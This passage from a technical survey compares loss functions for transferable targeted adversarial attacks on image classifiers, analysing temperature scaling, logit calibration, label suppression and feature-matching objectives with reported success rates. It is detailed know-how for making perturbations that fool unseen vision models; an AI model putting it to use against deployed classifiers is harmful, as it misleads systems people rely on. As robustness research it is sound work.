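Zhao and colleagues kept the budget fixed at 16, which removes most of this ambiguity. In attacks from a single surrogate, the target-logit loss did much better than the Carlini-Wagner loss at every κ they tested. Raising κ generally improved the Carlini-Wagner results up to a point, then made them worse. The Carlini-Wagner loss also converged slowly, and early in the attack it did worse than even cross-entropy. They suggest that pushing other classes down may be unnecessary and may keep the target's logit from rising as high as it could.

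They report that leaving κ out worked about as well as the better settings of κ, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. If leaving κ out removes the floor, very high values should have worked equally well, because a floor that the margin never reaches does not affect the gradient. The decline at high κ may therefore be partly noise, or it may come from how they implemented the loss.

### Margin saturation under cross-entropy

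Weng and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of margins. They argue that cross-entropy transfers poorly because it stops widening the margin too early.

The target logit's average lead over its 20 strongest competitors was measured for 50 images over 300 steps on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the leading logits all rose quickly in the first few steps. The target's lead then levelled off at about 10, after which the target and competing logits fell together. With the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss, the lead levelled off slightly later.

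Their explanation starts from the softmax. With only two classes and a margin of $m$, the target's probability is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Counting only the target class and its strongest competitor, the target's softmax probability is 0.9975 at a logit margin of 6 and 0.99995 at a margin of 10, where cross-entropy can barely fall any further. The rationale for scaling the logits is that if cross-entropy stalls at a margin of $v$, dividing every logit by $s$ before the softmax should let the true margin grow to about $s \times v$. A divisor of 5 would move the plateau from about 10 to about 50.

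This explains why the loss stops falling, but not fully why the margin stops growing. A smaller gradient alone should not normally stall an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. The gradient's direction may also contribute, because when the strongest competitor's logit falls, another class becomes the strongest competitor. An attack that pushes down one competitor after another could easily fail to widen the target's average margin over 20 of them.

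### Three ways to rescale the logits

Weng and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest divides every logit by a constant temperature, $\tilde z_i = z_i / T$, and then applies cross-entropy as usual. Its gradient at the features is

$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1 - p_t}{T}\Big(W_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i W_i\Big)$$

where $p_t$ and the competitors' shares $q_i$ now come from the divided logits. With logits of 10, 4 and 2, setting T to 5 lowers $p_t$ from 0.997 to 0.67. The factor in front of the bracket rises from 0.003 to 0.067, and the stronger competitor's share falls from 88% to 60%.

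The second remedy replaces the constant with the gap between the two highest logits at each step, $\hat z_1 - \hat z_2$:

$$\tilde z_i = \frac{z_i}{\hat z_1 - \hat z_2}$$

In the example the gap is 6, so this step is the same as one with T = 6. Dividing by the gap always leaves the top two logits 1 apart, so once the target leads, its probability cannot exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and the softmax never saturates.

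For this to work, the attack has to treat the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. Raising the target's logit from 10 to 20 widens the gap from 6 to 16. If the gradient accounted for that change, the attack would lower the target's logit, because raising it would increase the loss from 0.49 to 0.53.

The adaptive divisor also has a weakness early in the attack. Until the target reaches the top two, the divisor is the gap between two other classes, which is unrelated to the target's progress. If their logits differ by only 0.1, the step has a temperature of 0.1, far sharper than ordinary cross-entropy. This may be why the method does poorly when the target starts low in the surrogate's ranking.

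The third remedy uses the angle between the features and the target's weight vector:

$$L_{angle} = -\frac{W_t^T \phi}{\lVert W_t \rVert\, \lVert \phi \rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle with its sign reversed, so minimising the loss turns the features toward $W_t$. (Wang and colleagues describe the method as minimising the cosine similarity, which is the opposite of what it does.) Dividing by the two lengths limits every logit to between −1 and 1 if the constants $b_i$ are left out. A softmax over 1,000 such logits would be almost flat. Even with the target's logit at 1 and all the others at −1, the target's probability would be only 0.7%. Weng and colleagues therefore drop the softmax and use the cosine itself.

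Its gradient shows how it differs from the target-logit loss. If $\theta$ is the angle, then

$$\frac{\partial L_{angle}}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1}{\lVert \phi \rVert}\left(\frac{W_t}{\lVert W_t \rVert} - \cos\theta\, \frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}\right)$$

The second term in the bracket removes the part of $W_t$ that points along the features, so the remainder turns the features without lengthening them. Doubling the size of all the features can lower the target-logit loss, even though it also raises the competitors' positive logits, but it does not lower the angle loss.

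### Why a large temperature gives the target-logit loss

When T is much larger than the differences between the logits, the values $e^{z_i/T}$ are all nearly equal, and each of the $N$ classes gets a probability of about $1/N$. Writing the gradient as a sum over all classes and putting in these probabilities gives

$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \phi} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i (W_i - W_t) \approx -\frac{1}{T}\Big(W_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i W_i\Big)$$

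The last term is the average of all the weight vectors, which is nearly zero because of how classifiers learn. When a classifier trains with cross-entropy, each picture changes the weight vectors in proportion to the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Those differences add up to zero across the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the weight vectors where it began, and weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights, pulls it toward zero. That leaves

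$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \phi} \approx -\frac{W_t}{T}$$

This is the gradient of the target-logit loss divided by T, and dividing by T changes no signs. Consistent with this, the success rate at T = 100 was within 1.3 percentage points of the rate with the target-logit loss for all twelve surrogate and victim pairs.

### Results with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16

The table gives success rates after 300 steps, from the same five-run comparison in which Weng and colleagues tested cross-entropy and the target logit.

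| Objective | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 (ordinary) | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 36.1% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
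| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 72.3% | 44.7% | 13.9% |
| Target logit | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% |
| Top-two gap | 76.5% | 47.2% | 14.5% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 47.8% | 0.5% |
| T = 5 plus angle | 82.4% | 61.9% | 2.3% |
| Top-two gap plus angle | 78.1% | 52.7% | 14.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from fixing ordinary cross-entropy. With ResNet-50 as the source model, raising the temperature T from 1 to 5 adds 35 points, but the result is only six points better than the target-logit loss. Dividing the logits by 5 also helped when Weng and colleagues trained generator networks to produce the perturbations.

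Combining T = 5 with the angle loss gives the best result when ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 is the source model. With DenseNet-121, it adds 14 points over T = 5 alone. Combining T = 5 with the top-two gap adds nothing, which Weng and colleagues explain by the two methods' very similar gradient directions. This similarity is expected, since the top-two gap is only a temperature that changes from step to step.

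The target's logit on the surrogate is a poor predictor of transfer. In the ResNet-50 plots, T = 5 produces a much lower target logit than the target-logit loss does, yet it transfers better. This is evidence against simply maximizing that logit.

Much of the ranking reverses when VGG-16 is the surrogate. T = 5 does clearly worse than the target-logit loss, and the angle loss fails almost completely, with success rates of 0.5% on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and 0.1% on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues don't explain this. Transfer from VGG-16 may depend on making the target's features large, which the angle loss doesn't encourage. Combining the angle loss with T = 20 brings the rate on DenseNet-121 back up to 13.3%, and the top-two gap does slightly better than that with or without the angle loss. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, none of the objectives they tried, alone or combined,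 exceeded 3.5% on any victim.

Weng and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer layers need a higher temperature. The best overall temperature was 5 for ResNet-50 and 10 for the shallower ResNet-18. It was 20 for VGG-19 and 50 for the shallower VGG-16. The evidence for a rule is weak, because it comes from two pairs of networks and results at neighbouring temperatures often differ by only a point or two.

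The best temperature also depends on the victim. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, T = 5 was very effective mainly against other VGG networks. It beat the target-logit loss on VGG-16, 90.5% to 84.2%, but lost to it on DenseNet-121, 10.6% to 15.8%.

Even this weakness may depend on the rest of the attack. When Weng and colleagues used object-based diverse input, a stronger transformation that shows the picture on the surface of rendered 3D objects before computing each gradient, T = 5 no longer lost to the target-logit loss. With VGG-16 as the source model, the average success rate over nine victim models was 37.7% with the target-logit loss, 41.9% with T = 5 and 41.7% with the top-two gap.

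### Why one margin loss loses and others win

All these losses except the plain target logit and the angle push competitors down, but doing so hurts with the Carlini-Wagner loss and helps with T = 5. The clearest difference between these two is in their directions. For the example with logits of 10, 4 and 2, let $W_1$ be the weight vector of the competitor with logit 4 and $W_2$ that of the competitor with logit 2.

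| Loss | Direction in which the loss pushes the features |
|---|---|
| Target logit | $W_t$ |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | $W_t - 0.60\,W_1 - 0.40\,W_2$ |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | $W_t - 0.88\,W_1 - 0.12\,W_2$ |
| Carlini-Wagner, margin below κ | $W_t - W_1$ |

The Carlini-Wagner loss puts the whole downward push on one class. Cross-entropy does nearly the same, and T = 5 divides the push more evenly. At T = 0.5 the shares are 98% and 2%, which is almost the Carlini-Wagner direction. In fact, multiplying the cross-entropy loss by T and letting T shrink to zero gives the Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 0:

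$$T \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{(z_i - z_t)/T}\Big) \;\to\; \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t\Big)$$

The Carlini-Wagner loss and the target-logit loss are at opposite ends of one scale, with ordinary cross-entropy fairly near the Carlini-Wagner end. With ResNet-50 as the source model, transfer improves steadily from T = 0.5 to T = 5, then declines slightly as the objective approaches the target-logit loss.

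With only three classes, T = 5 looks further from the target-logit loss than it usually is. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 classes, with the strongest competitor at 14, nine others at 10 and the remaining 989 at 0. Ordinary cross-entropy puts 99.9% of the downward push on the ten strongest competitors. T = 5 puts only about 8% on them and spreads the rest over the other 989. Since an even push against every class amounts to moving along $W_t$, T = 5 is close to the target-logit loss with a mild extra push against the strongest competitors. (The logits are invented, and as they spread apart during an attack, the push becomes more concentrated again.)

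On this reading, Zhao and colleagues were right that suppressing competing classes can hinder transfer, but their point applies to suppressing one or two of them. The victim model may have different strong competitors, and suppressing many classes lightly is more likely to include the victim's strongest ones.

This explanation is still partly conjecture, because changing T also changes the size of the gradient. It also doesn't fit well with one observation. Zhao and colleagues describe the Carlini-Wagner loss as worse than cross-entropy at an early stage, which implies that it caught up later. If only the gradient's direction mattered, the Carlini-Wagner loss should have stayed behind, because cross-entropy is closer to the best part of the scale.

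Gradient size might explain the discrepancy. The Carlini-Wagner gradient keeps its full size until the margin reaches κ, whereas the gradient at T = 0.5 shrinks even faster than that of ordinary cross-entropy, so the two may behave quite differently despite their similar directions. Running both losses and T = 5 in the same attack, with every gradient divided by its length, would separate the effects of size and direction.

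### Normalised logit calibration

The best temperature varies between surrogates, which is inconvenient for an attacker with a new one. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, looked for a divisor that sets itself. They found that the highest logit's lead over the average logit varies a lot from image to image, and that the spread of the logits varies between networks. Their divisor uses both:

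$$\tilde z_i = \frac{z_i}{C}, \qquad C = \frac{\hat z_1 - \mu}{\sigma T}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the logits and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The divisor is the number of standard deviations between the highest logit and the mean, divided by $T$. A larger $T$ therefore makes the softmax sharper, which is the opposite of how temperature usually works. The default is $T = 2$.

With T = 2, this divisor can't exceed about 15.8, because none of 1,000 numbers can be more than $\sqrt{999}$, or about 31.6, standard deviations above their mean. The attack therefore never reaches the very large temperatures at which cross-entropy turns into the target-logit loss, however high the target's logit rises.

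A simpler version divides by $\sigma T$ alone. Its divisor has no such limit, and the standard deviation keeps growing as the attack raises the target's logit. Weng, Luo and Li think this flattens the softmax too much.

The comparison of objectives used resized diverse input, a variant of input diversity that shrinks the enlarged image back to its original size. The figures are averages over sixteen networks, including the surrogate.

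| Objective | From ResNet-50 | From adversarially trained ResNet-50 | From DenseNet-121 | From Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 34.8% | 55.7% | 24.2% | 9.2% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 37.3% | 58.8% | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 37.1% | 57.6% | 25.7% | 9.3% |
| Top-two gap | 37.1% | 58.5% | 25.4% | 9.5% |
| Standard deviation only | 36.3% | 57.0% | 25.3% | 9.4% |
| Normalised | 37.8% | 60.6% | 26.1% | 9.4% |

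Normalised calibration beats the best fixed temperature on three of the four surrogates, by 0.5, 1.8 and 0.4 points. Another table in the same paper gives normalised rates of 37.7%, 59.6%, 25.3% and 9.4% for what appears to be the same attack on the same networks. The 25.3% from DenseNet-121 is lower than the rates for both T = 5 and T = 10. The method's advantage over a well-chosen temperature is thus about as large as the variation between the two tables, though not having to choose a temperature is useful.

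Its advantage over the target-logit loss is better supported. With each of the four surrogates, it raised the average success rate of six of the seven attacks that Weng, Luo and Li tried, by 0.1 to 5.0 percentage points. It lowered the rate by 0.2 to 1.7 points for the seventh attack, which averages gradients over darkened copies of the image. They suspect that scaling down the pixel values changes the size of the features and disrupts the calibration.

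On the temperature scale, lowering T raises the divisor, which should bring the attack closer to the target-logit loss, and the results for different values of T fit this. In attacks from ResNet-50 that also disturbed the surrogate's features with truncated feature mixing, the average success rate over ten ordinary networks was 75.4% with the target-logit loss, 76.9% with normalised calibration at T = 1 and 80.6% at T = 2.

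### Suppressing the true label and other confident labels

With rescaling, the surrogate's current logits still determine which classes the attack pushes down. An attack can instead choose those classes explicitly, starting with the true class. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* presents this as a remedy for a separate problem, the "restoring effect", in which another model assigns the true label to an image that fooled the surrogate.

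In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues attacked a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, with "church" as the target label. The attack reduced ResNet-50's confidence in "bulbul" from 0.96 to 0.0, but Inception-v3 still gave that label a confidence of 0.87.

Ordinary cross-entropy can do little about this, because it barely pushes down a class that the surrogate already considers unlikely. Zeng and colleagues therefore give the true class's logit, $z_y$, a fixed weight:

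$$L = -(z_t - 0.2\,z_y)$$

The gradient at the features is $-(W_t - 0.2\,W_y)$, no matter how the surrogate currently ranks the true class. If both weight vectors have length 1, a small step against this gradient changes the true class's logit in proportion to $W_y^T W_t - 0.2$. The logit therefore falls if the dot product of the two weight vectors is below 0.2. Above 0.2, the logit still rises, but more slowly than under the target-logit loss. The triplet term of Li and colleagues also pushes the image away from its true class, but it stops once the target is slightly ahead.

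*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) finds that the target-logit loss has the same weakness, since the true class's logit may rise during the attack unless it is explicitly suppressed. Its balanced logit loss therefore uses both the target's logit and the true class's logit. The paper also proposes transforming the logits before they enter an existing loss, to counter the shrinking gradient of cross-entropy and the growing gradient of Poincaré-plus-triplet. It reports that this transformation considerably improves targeted transfer.

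Zeng and colleagues also suppress other classes to which the surrogate assigns high probability. They attacked images on ResNet-50 and divided the labels, excluding the true one, into those ranked 2 to 500 and those ranked 501 to 1,000. The higher-ranked group also had the higher average confidence on Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. This comparison is too coarse to show whether the surrogate and the victim have the same strongest competitor, because two models can rank the same 500 classes highest but put a different one first.

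Simply pushing the likely classes down has a drawback, because many of them resemble the target. When the target is "bulbul", they may include other birds such as "jay" and "jacamar", and lowering those would also lower "bulbul". Zeng and colleagues avoid this by removing the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the main one. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss above and $h$ is the gradient of the summed logits of ten likely classes, they compute

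$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h^T g}{g^T g}\, g$$

and move the image against $g + 0.5\,h_\perp$. Because $h_\perp$ is perpendicular to $g$, adding it does not, for a very small step, change how fast the main loss falls.

This example has one competing class and ignores the true class. The competitor's and target's weight vectors each have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The figures are for a unit step in the features, before the attack takes the sign of the gradient.

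| Direction | Target's logit | Competitor's logit |
|---|---|---|
| $W_t$ alone | +1.00 | +0.60 |
| $W_t - 0.5\,W_c$ | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| $W_t$ with the perpendicular correction | +1.00 | +0.28 |

The correction cuts the competitor's rise by more than half without reducing the target's. In the actual attack, however, taking the sign of each value distorts the combined direction, so the correction can reverse the step for some colour values where the original step was raising the target.

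The attack runs for 200 steps. For the first 150, it uses only the loss with the true class. It then picks the ten likely classes from the resulting image and adds the correction for the last 50 steps. Its success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 74.9%, compared with 70.0% for the target-logit loss. In the reverse direction, it was 48.1%, compared with 42.6%. With three surrogates attacked together and the fourth network held out, the average was 67.9%, compared with 65.0%.

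VGG-16 and Inception-v3 again benefited little as source models. With VGG-16, the rate stayed at 13.6% on DenseNet-121 and rose by one point on ResNet-50. With Inception-v3, the three changes were between −0.1 and +0.9 points. These main results combine both kinds of suppression, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from suppressing the true class and how much from suppressing the ten others.

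## Objectives that match the target class's features

The losses described so far are all output losses, computed from the surrogate's class scores. A feature-based objective instead uses the activations of an intermediate layer, and usually changes the image until they resemble those of the target class. Early feature-based attacks far outperformed output losses, but mostly in comparisons with cross-entropy run for a few steps without input diversity. It's much less clear that feature-based attacks beat the target-logit loss when it runs for hundreds of steps. The evidence for feature terms is strongest when they are added to an output loss or used for a short refinement after one.

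### Why a middle layer might transfer better

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, give the main argument for basing the attack on a network's intermediate layers. A classifier's early and middle layers build features that describe the pictures, and its last layers turn those features into scores. Any network trained for the same task needs descriptive features, so different architectures may learn similar ones, but the final processing may be specific to each architecture. On this view, the attacker should choose a layer deep enough to represent the target class but not so deep that it has specialised to its architecture.

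They attacked using features from one layer at a time, at many depths. Targeted success rose with depth, peaked before the output, and then fell. The best layer in ResNet-50 was the fifth of six blocks in the third of its four stages, and in DenseNet-121 it was the end of the third of four dense blocks. For each surrogate, the best layer stayed the same when the victim changed, so an attacker can find it by using a second network as a stand-in for the victim.

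They also trained small classifiers on each layer's features and measured how well these agreed with the surrogate's output. Agreement was low in the early layers and rose sharply just after the best layer for attacking, as expected if the surrogate starts to specialise there. However, neither measurement directly compares the features of two networks, so attacks from late layers could work poorly for another reason, such as a gradient that vanishes sooner.

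Moving to a middle layer helped little when the surrogate was VGG-19, whose best layer gave an average targeted success rate of only 2.3%, compared with 18% for ResNet-50 and 34% for DenseNet-121. Inkawhich and colleagues found that VGG-19's features separate the classes less cleanly, which may partly explain the low rate.

### Matching one picture's activations

The Activation Attack, which Inkawhich and other co-authors published in 2019, has the simplest feature objective. The attacker picks one photograph of the target class, $x_{tgt}$, and minimises the distance between its activations and those of the altered image at layer $l$:

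$$L_{AA} = \lVert f_l(x') - f_l(x_{tgt}) \rVert_2$$

Here $f_l$ is the feature map, a grid of positions with one activation per channel at each position. For a 224 by 224 image, the feature map at the end of ResNet-50's third stage has 1,024 channels on a 14 by 14 grid. The attack searches a small gallery and chooses the photograph whose activations are furthest from the original image's.

Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, object that this distance compares the two maps position by position. It therefore penalises differences in where a dog appears in the picture, even though a dog's position doesn't change its class. Suppose one channel responds to dogs' ears and the grid has only four positions. If the target photograph gives (0, 0, 0, 1) and the altered image gives (1, 0, 0, 0), the squared distance is 2. An altered image with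 no ear gives (0, 0, 0, 0) and a squared distance of 1, so it is the better match under the Activation Attack's objective.

Their remedy is to compare statistics that ignore position. Global alignment matches each channel's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the grid:

$$L_G = \lVert \mu(x') - \mu(x_{tgt}) \rVert + \lVert \sigma^2(x') - \sigma^2(x_{tgt}) \rVert$$

In the ear example this loss is zero, because both maps contain one 1 and three 0s.

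Pair-wise alignment treats the map as a collection of $M$ feature vectors, one per position. Writing $s_i$ for the altered image's vectors and $t_i$ for the photograph's, it minimises

$$L_P = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\big[k(s_i, s_j) + k(t_i, t_j) - 2k(s_i, t_j)\big]$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two vectors are and determines what the loss matches. With the linear kernel $s^Tt$, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two average vectors, so it contains little that global alignment lacks. With $(s^Tt)^2$, the version of the polynomial kernel that worked best, it becomes

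$$L_P = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i s_i^T - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i t_i t_i^T \Big\rVert_F^2$$

Each entry of these matrices is the average product of two channels over the grid, so the squared kernel matches which channels are active together. This could help identify a class if, say, fur and ears in the same place indicate a dog better than either does alone.

Gao and colleagues tested the losses on 5,000 photographs with random target classes.

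| Objective | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output loss with momentum | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Activation Attack | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Global alignment | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Pair-wise, linear kernel | 3.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pair-wise, Gaussian kernel | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Pair-wise, polynomial kernel | 7.4% | 6.1% | 1.0% |

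The Activation Attack does worse than the output loss on all three pairs, and only the polynomial kernel clearly beats the output loss on transfers from ResNet-50. The Gaussian kernel's poor result does not fit the theory well. Gao and colleagues justify pair-wise alignment by noting that its loss is zero only when the two feature distributions are identical, which is true for the Gaussian kernel but not for the other two. Those two match only certain averages, so matching the right averages seems to have mattered more than matching the full distributions.

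Each method picks the gallery photograph that is furthest away by its own measure, so the comparison changes the target photograph as well as the loss. Part of the polynomial kernel's lead over the Activation Attack may therefore come from better targets.

The results also show that matching the target class's features doesn't guarantee the target label, even on the surrogate. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the polynomial kernel succeeded on 7.4% of all images but on 14.9% of those that the surrogate classified as the target, so the surrogate can have classified at most about half of the images that way.

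### Matching a class's feature distribution

A single photograph is a narrow description of a class. The Feature Distribution Attack, or FDA, which Inkawhich and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces it with a trained classifier. For a chosen layer and target class, the attacker runs ImageNet's training pictures through the surrogate up to that layer and trains a small network, $g_{l,t}$, to estimate the probability that a feature map came from the target class. The surrogate's own weights stay fixed. The attack then alters the image to raise that probability:

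$$L_{FDA} = -\log g_{l,t}\big(f_l(x')\big) - \eta\,\frac{\lVert f_l(x') - f_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_2}$$

The second term rewards moving away from the clean image's features in any direction. In attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with targets drawn at random from all 1,000 classes, adding this term raised the success rate from 12.6% to 24.3%. A version that instead lowered the probability of the true class at the same layer reached 15.9%, and cross-entropy with momentum reached 2.9%. All these attacks ran for ten steps with ε = 16.

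The second term helps surprisingly much given that its weight η was only 0.000001, probably because the first term saturates. The gradient of the first term is proportional to $1 - g_{l,t}$, so it nearly disappears once the small classifier is almost certain of the target class. The second term can then set the direction of the update even though its gradient is tiny, because the attack divides each gradient by its size before adding it to the momentum.

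In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) extended FDA by averaging the objective over up to five layers and adding the surrogate's ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.0001. They chose the layers greedily on 200 held-out pictures, starting with the best single layer and then adding whichever helped most. The rates below are averages over 75,000 attacks per pair, again with ten steps and ε = 16.

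| Objective | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with momentum | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| FDA, one layer | 19.4% | 13.6% | 20.4% |
| FDA, five layers | 38.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% |
| FDA, one layer, plus cross-entropy | 40.3% | 24.9% | 37.4% |
| FDA, five layers, plus cross-entropy | 57.9% | 43.5% | 50.1% |

The FDA rows can be compared with one another because they share the same images, surrogate and number of steps. Cross-entropy does very badly alone, but adding it to one-layer FDA roughly doubles the success rate on all three pairs. Inkawhich and colleagues explained this by measuring how strongly each layer's features resembled the target class. With one-layer FDA, the resemblance was close to complete in the middle of the surrogate but dropped sharply in the last few layers of both the surrogate and the victim. Adding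 cross-entropy restored it in those last layers. Cross-entropy alone changed the surrogate's last layers but had very little effect on any layer of the victim.

The comparison with cross-entropy alone is less fair. FDA used small classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled images, while the cross-entropy attack used momentum without input diversity and stopped after ten steps. The type of small classifier may also matter. The same one-layer attack from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 scored 30.9% in the first FDA paper, which used fully connected classifiers, and 20.4% in the second, which used convolutional ones.

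The best evidence that features transfer where decision boundaries don't comes from an experiment in which the surrogate and victims had different label sets. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the victims were two DenseNet-121 networks, each trained on only 15 broad classes such as "bird" and "boat". The victims' boundaries therefore had to differ from the surrogate's. Five-layer FDA reached the target on 45.5% of attempts for both victims, while cross-entropy alone succeeded on about 3%. Adding cross-entropy to FDA lowered its rates to 36.3% and 37.5%, although it had helped when the label sets matched. The two FDA versions differed only in that term, so the drop of eight or nine points isolates the harm from using the surrogate's own boundaries.

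When the label sets match, the target-logit loss appears to do better than FDA. Zhao and colleagues compared them in the unlimited setting described earlier, where attacks start from noise and may change pixels by any amount. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, four-layer FDA with cross-entropy had a success rate of 65.8%, compared with 84.1% for the target-logit loss. On VGG-16, the rates were 48.1% and 74.2%.

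But FDA's code was not available, so the FDA figures are those Inkawhich and colleagues had published. Their own cross-entropy baseline for the same task reached 10.1% on DenseNet-121, while Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy attack reached 69.3%. Because the loss was the same, the 59-point difference must come from the rest of the attack. The most likely cause is input diversity, which Zhao and colleagues normally used and don't mention removing here, whereas the earlier baseline used plain gradient descent. FDA might also have gained from input diversity, so the comparison doesn't show that the target's logit is a better objective than the target's features.

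### Matching the whole image to a crop

The self-universality attack needs neither target photographs nor extra classifiers. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* starts from the idea that a perturbation which works on many images should also work on many networks. The evidence for this is fairly thin, since it comes from only two attacks. Perturbations made with momentum, smoothing and input diversity transferred better between networks than those from the basic attack, and they also worked on more of the other images. The idea still led to a useful loss function.

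At each step, the attack cuts out a random piece of the clean image covering a tenth of its area and enlarges it to full size. It adds the same perturbation $\delta$ to the whole image $x$ and to the enlarged crop $\hat{x}$, then minimises

$$L = J(x + \delta, y_t) + J(\hat{x} + \delta, y_t) - \lambda \cos\big(f_l(x+\delta),\, f_l(\hat{x}+\delta)\big)$$

$J$ can be cross-entropy or the target-logit loss. The last term, the feature term, rewards similar features in the two altered images. The images show different content but carry the same perturbation, so their features become most alike when the perturbation dominates the content. Only the two $J$ terms steer toward the target class, because the feature term doesn't refer to it. The best layer was again in the third of four stages.

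These are success rates after 300 steps.

| Objective | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.3% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Cross-entropy with self-universality | 54.2% | 39.4% | 3.2% |
| Target logit | 71.8% | 43.7% | 13.7% |
| Target logit with self-universality | 75.5% | 50.2% | 16.1% |

The paper also separates the effect of the crops from that of the feature term. Averaged over the pairs, cross-entropy reached 9.8% alone, 10.9% with the crops, and 15.6% with both the crops and the feature term. The last two attacks differ only in the feature term, so the 4.7-point gain is due to the objective. The paper gives no matching breakdown for the target-logit loss, where some of the improvement could come from the crops.

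Cross-entropy gains more from the feature term than the target-logit loss does on all three pairs, probably because the feature term's influence grows during the attack. The best weight λ was only 0.001, so the feature term has little influence early on. As the surrogate grows more confident, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks and the feature term determines more of the update direction. The gradient of the target-logit loss has no such built-in decline. The paper's measurements fit this explanation, since the gradient of the combined loss didn't vanish as that of cross-entropy did.

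A late takeover may also explain why the method needs many steps. In attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, adding self-universality to cross-entropy lowered the success rate after 20 steps from 27.1% to 6.2%.

### Refining a finished attack in feature space

Another approach is to use an output loss for all but the last few steps, then switch to a feature objective. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares three ways of doing this.

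The oldest is the intermediate-level attack. It pushes the features further in the direction that the finished attack moved them, $f_l(x') - f_l(x)$.

Feature-space fine-tuning works out which features matter for the target class. It hides random parts of the altered image, computes the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the features, and averages the result over many such masks. Hiding parts of the image is meant to cancel the surrogate's peculiarities. The average, $\Delta_t$, gives each activation a weight. The attack computes similar weights, $\Delta_y$, for the true class on the clean image, then spends ten steps maximising

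$$(\Delta_t - 0.2\,\Delta_y) \cdot f_l(x')$$

A gradient measures how much a logit changes per unit of each activation, so multiplying $\Delta_t$ by the features gives a linear approximation to the target's logit. The objective is therefore close to the target's logit minus 0.2 times the true class's logit, the same combination that Zeng and colleagues use at the output. Here, however, the weights stay fixed during the refinement, and the surrogate's later layers no longer affect the direction.

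After five warm-up steps, the averaging variant takes a weighted average of the images from the refinement instead of using only the last one. Each image gets 0.8 times the weight of the one after it. The fine-tuned image tends to circle the edge of a region where the target's logit is high, so the average should land nearer the middle.

The table shows success rates for attacks without refinement, which ran for 200 steps, and for attacks that ran for 160 steps before refinement.

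| Refinement | Cross-entropy, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Target logit, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy, DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | Target logit, DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 70.0% | 11.3% | 37.1% |
| Intermediate-level attack | 61.9% | 73.5% | 27.6% | 49.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.4% | 75.3% | 34.8% | 49.3% |
| Fine-tuning with averaging | 66.3% | 78.6% | 50.3% | 53.2% |

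This is a fairly clean test of changing the objective late in the attack, since the refined attacks use the same surrogate and starting loss but fewer steps. The step count leaves out the extra work of computing the feature weights. All three refinements help, and cross-entropy gains most. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, cross-entropy refined with averaging scores well above the unrefined target-logit loss.

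It's less clear how much the averaging itself contributes, because the averaging variant also hides patches instead of single pixels and smooths the feature weights. The main results don't separate the effects of these three changes.

Refinement is also less reliable when the surrogate is an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In attacks on DenseNet-121 with the target-logit loss, plain fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 78.6% to 76.0%, and the averaging variant raised it only to 79.3%. Both methods still helped in attacks on VGG-16.

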